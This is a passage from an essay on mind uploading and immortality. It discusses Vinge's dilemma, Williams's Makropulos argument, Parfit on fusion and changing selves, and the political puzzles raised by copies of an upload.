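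Uploading alone doesn't get around this. In the 1998 discussion by Finney and colleagues, Vinge pointed out that speeding up an uploaded mind doesn't make it any greater, so its immortality would still be limited to "the compass of the original blueprint".

An upload wouldn't have to repeat itself literally, like Vinge's tape loop, because it wouldn't run out of new states. The lowest estimate of the memory needed for a human-scale model is one petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allows at least 2^(8 × 10¹⁵) possible states. An upload that had entered a trillion new states every second since the universe began would have used about 4 × 10²⁹ of them, a negligible fraction. But most of the possible states would be gibberish or differ too little for anyone to notice. Vinge's worry is better understood as one about character, since someone can keep having new conversations and say the same things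 in them.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. His example came from a Karel Čapek play in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir and remains 42 years old for three hundred years. She becomes cold and bored, and finally refuses more of the elixir and dies. Williams thought we keep going because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to write an opera or see a child grow up, which give us a reason to stay alive. Elina will eventually run out of such desires if her character stays the same, but if it changes enough for her to have new ones, her endless life may no longer offer anything she wanted when she began it.

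John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. According to a summary of his argument on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), some pleasures exhaust themselves, as when someone climbs a mountain to prove that she can, but others come back if we space them out sensibly. You may not want another curry tonight, but you probably will by next Friday, and there is no obvious reason why this should stop after a couple of centuries.

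Others reply that some categorical desires never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the examples of love, friendship and a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works. Friendship seems a better example than science, because a mind of fixed size can follow proofs and theories only up to a certain length. There will always be more mathematics, but eventually the scientist won't be able to understand what remains. To keep learning, she will have to expand her mind, and she will then face the other half of Vinge's dilemma.

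Elina's case is also unusual because nobody else took the elixir. She had watched everyone she loved grow old, but in a world of uploads her friends could have stayed with her. Whether a person would tire of life probably depends on temperament as well as company. Williams's argument is about living forever, so someone who accepts it could still reasonably want another eight hundred years, with the option of stopping.

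A mind could also avoid the loop by forgetting. Someone who remembered only the last two centuries could read *Middlemarch* as if for the first time every few hundred years, without needing a bigger brain. But she would lose touch with her earlier self, much as a mind that grew would. Parfit imagined beings whose bodies lasted forever but whose memories and characters changed like this. He thought they would do better to speak of their earlier and later selves than to use "I" for their whole lives.

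Chalmers is more hopeful about growth, and thinks the original person would survive if engineers improved a mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. He and Vinge don't really contradict each other, because Chalmers is talking about continuity from one stage to the next, while Vinge is asking whether the original mind and the final one are directly connected at all.

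The later being need not be cold towards the earlier one. Vinge said that it would be everything the original was, "but vastly more". Most adults feel some tenderness for the child they used to be, though they no longer want what the child wanted and would refuse to live by its decisions. A seven-year-old who hopes to spend her life eating sweets and riding ponies may have a very good future, but it won't be the one she hoped for.

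### Horizon or singularity?

People who changed a little at a time might never notice a singularity. Vinge granted, in a message that Hanson forwarded in 1998, that it would be more like a receding horizon for anyone who became greater than human. If Dave's sister had kept her own brain and met him again after a century of improvements, she would see an enormous break between the brother she remembered and whatever was talking to her. He would remember only a series of upgrades that each seemed fairly modest.

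Vinge still preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". "Horizon" implies that the same traveller is there all the way, and he thought a large or fast enough change would put this in doubt. He compared such a change to the growth of a four-celled embryo into a child, which he thought the word "enhancement" hardly describes. He also considered computer systems made of many separate processes that can change very freely. If some of those processes were as capable as people, he found it hard to think of the result as "us" moving on to better things.

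The embryo is a slightly unfair comparison, because it has no memories or plans for the child to inherit. A grown person who became posthuman would have both, and could choose to keep many of them. But the comparison shows that gradual change can still leave the final being sharing only a history with the original one.

Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 debate, preferred to think of the self as a process. A fire can spread from one log to another without anyone asking whether the flame is the same object. Thinking of yourself this way may make changing beyond recognition less frightening, since a process is supposed to change. But a process can turn into something you would hate, so you would still have reason to care how it changes.

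Merging makes it harder to say how many people there are. Vinge suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others based on the bandwidth between them. Some evidence for this comes from surgery that treats epilepsy by cutting the bridge between the two halves of the brain. Parfit quotes the view that this creates "two separate spheres of consciousness". If so, connecting two minds might make them one, but the connection would have to be very good. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, share a bridge of brain tissue, and their family says that each can see through the other's eyes, but they still have different tastes and argue with each other.

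Parfit also considered two people fusing into one person. Someone who loves Palladio and plans to visit Venice could fuse with someone who loves Giotto and plans to visit Padua, and the resulting person could do both. But if one always votes Labour and the other always votes Conservative, the resulting person would not consistently support either party. Parfit thought fusion was neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and that people might choose whom to fuse with as carefully as they choose a husband or wife.

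### Who would still count as human?

*The Last Question*, a collection on the website Edge, includes the question of when "human being" will cease to be a meaningful category. The answer depends on what we use the category for. In biology, a human is a living organism of a particular species. A person with a brain implant is still one, just as somebody with a pacemaker is, but an upload isn't an organism. If a patient's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial ones, there would clearly be a human at the beginning and a machine at the end, but no single neuron's removal would end the patient's humanity.

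People also use "human" for a way of life. In *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, Tsuruta writes that most philosophers who have discussed immortality argue that an immortal life isn't a human life, because human lives should be finite. Tsuruta rejects their arguments and concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Even if an immortal life weren't a human one, that would hardly be a reason to die. We don't usually think a caterpillar is worse off for becoming a butterfly, though it stops living a caterpillar's life.

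Psychology matters more than species for predicting what someone will do. A newly uploaded accountant would probably still be vain about his singing and worry about his daughter, so what we know about humans would be a good guide to his behaviour. That knowledge would be a much worse guide to the behaviour of a biological human after doctors had edited his brain to remove jealousy, boredom and the need for company.

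People who declined to change would be human in every sense, so we could go on asking what humans will do as long as some of them were left. How their powerful neighbours treated them would matter a great deal. They would also have to decide whether to stick to their choice. Suppose that someone expects B more years of ordinary life and U years as an upload, and thinks there is a probability p that uploading preserves what she cares about. If she values all these years equally, uploading is the better bet when

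p × U > B.

With 40 years left and a thousand to gain, she should upload if p is above 4 percent. But she could wait until she had one year left, when she would risk much less and would have lost almost nothing by waiting. So even an enthusiast has a reason to put it off, unless she might die suddenly. She wouldn't learn by waiting whether uploads are conscious, since they would all say they were. And if she doesn't want to live for a thousand years, this calculation gives her no reason to upload.

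Other people's uploads would affect her anyway. Imagine a town of a thousand people in which one man uploads and makes 1,001 copies of himself. If every copy has a vote, they can outvote everyone else. If none of them does, the town has taken the vote away from someone who may still be the same person he was before he uploaded. Giving the copies one vote to share might work for a month, but after fifty years they would have different friends and opinions, and one vote could no longer represent them all.
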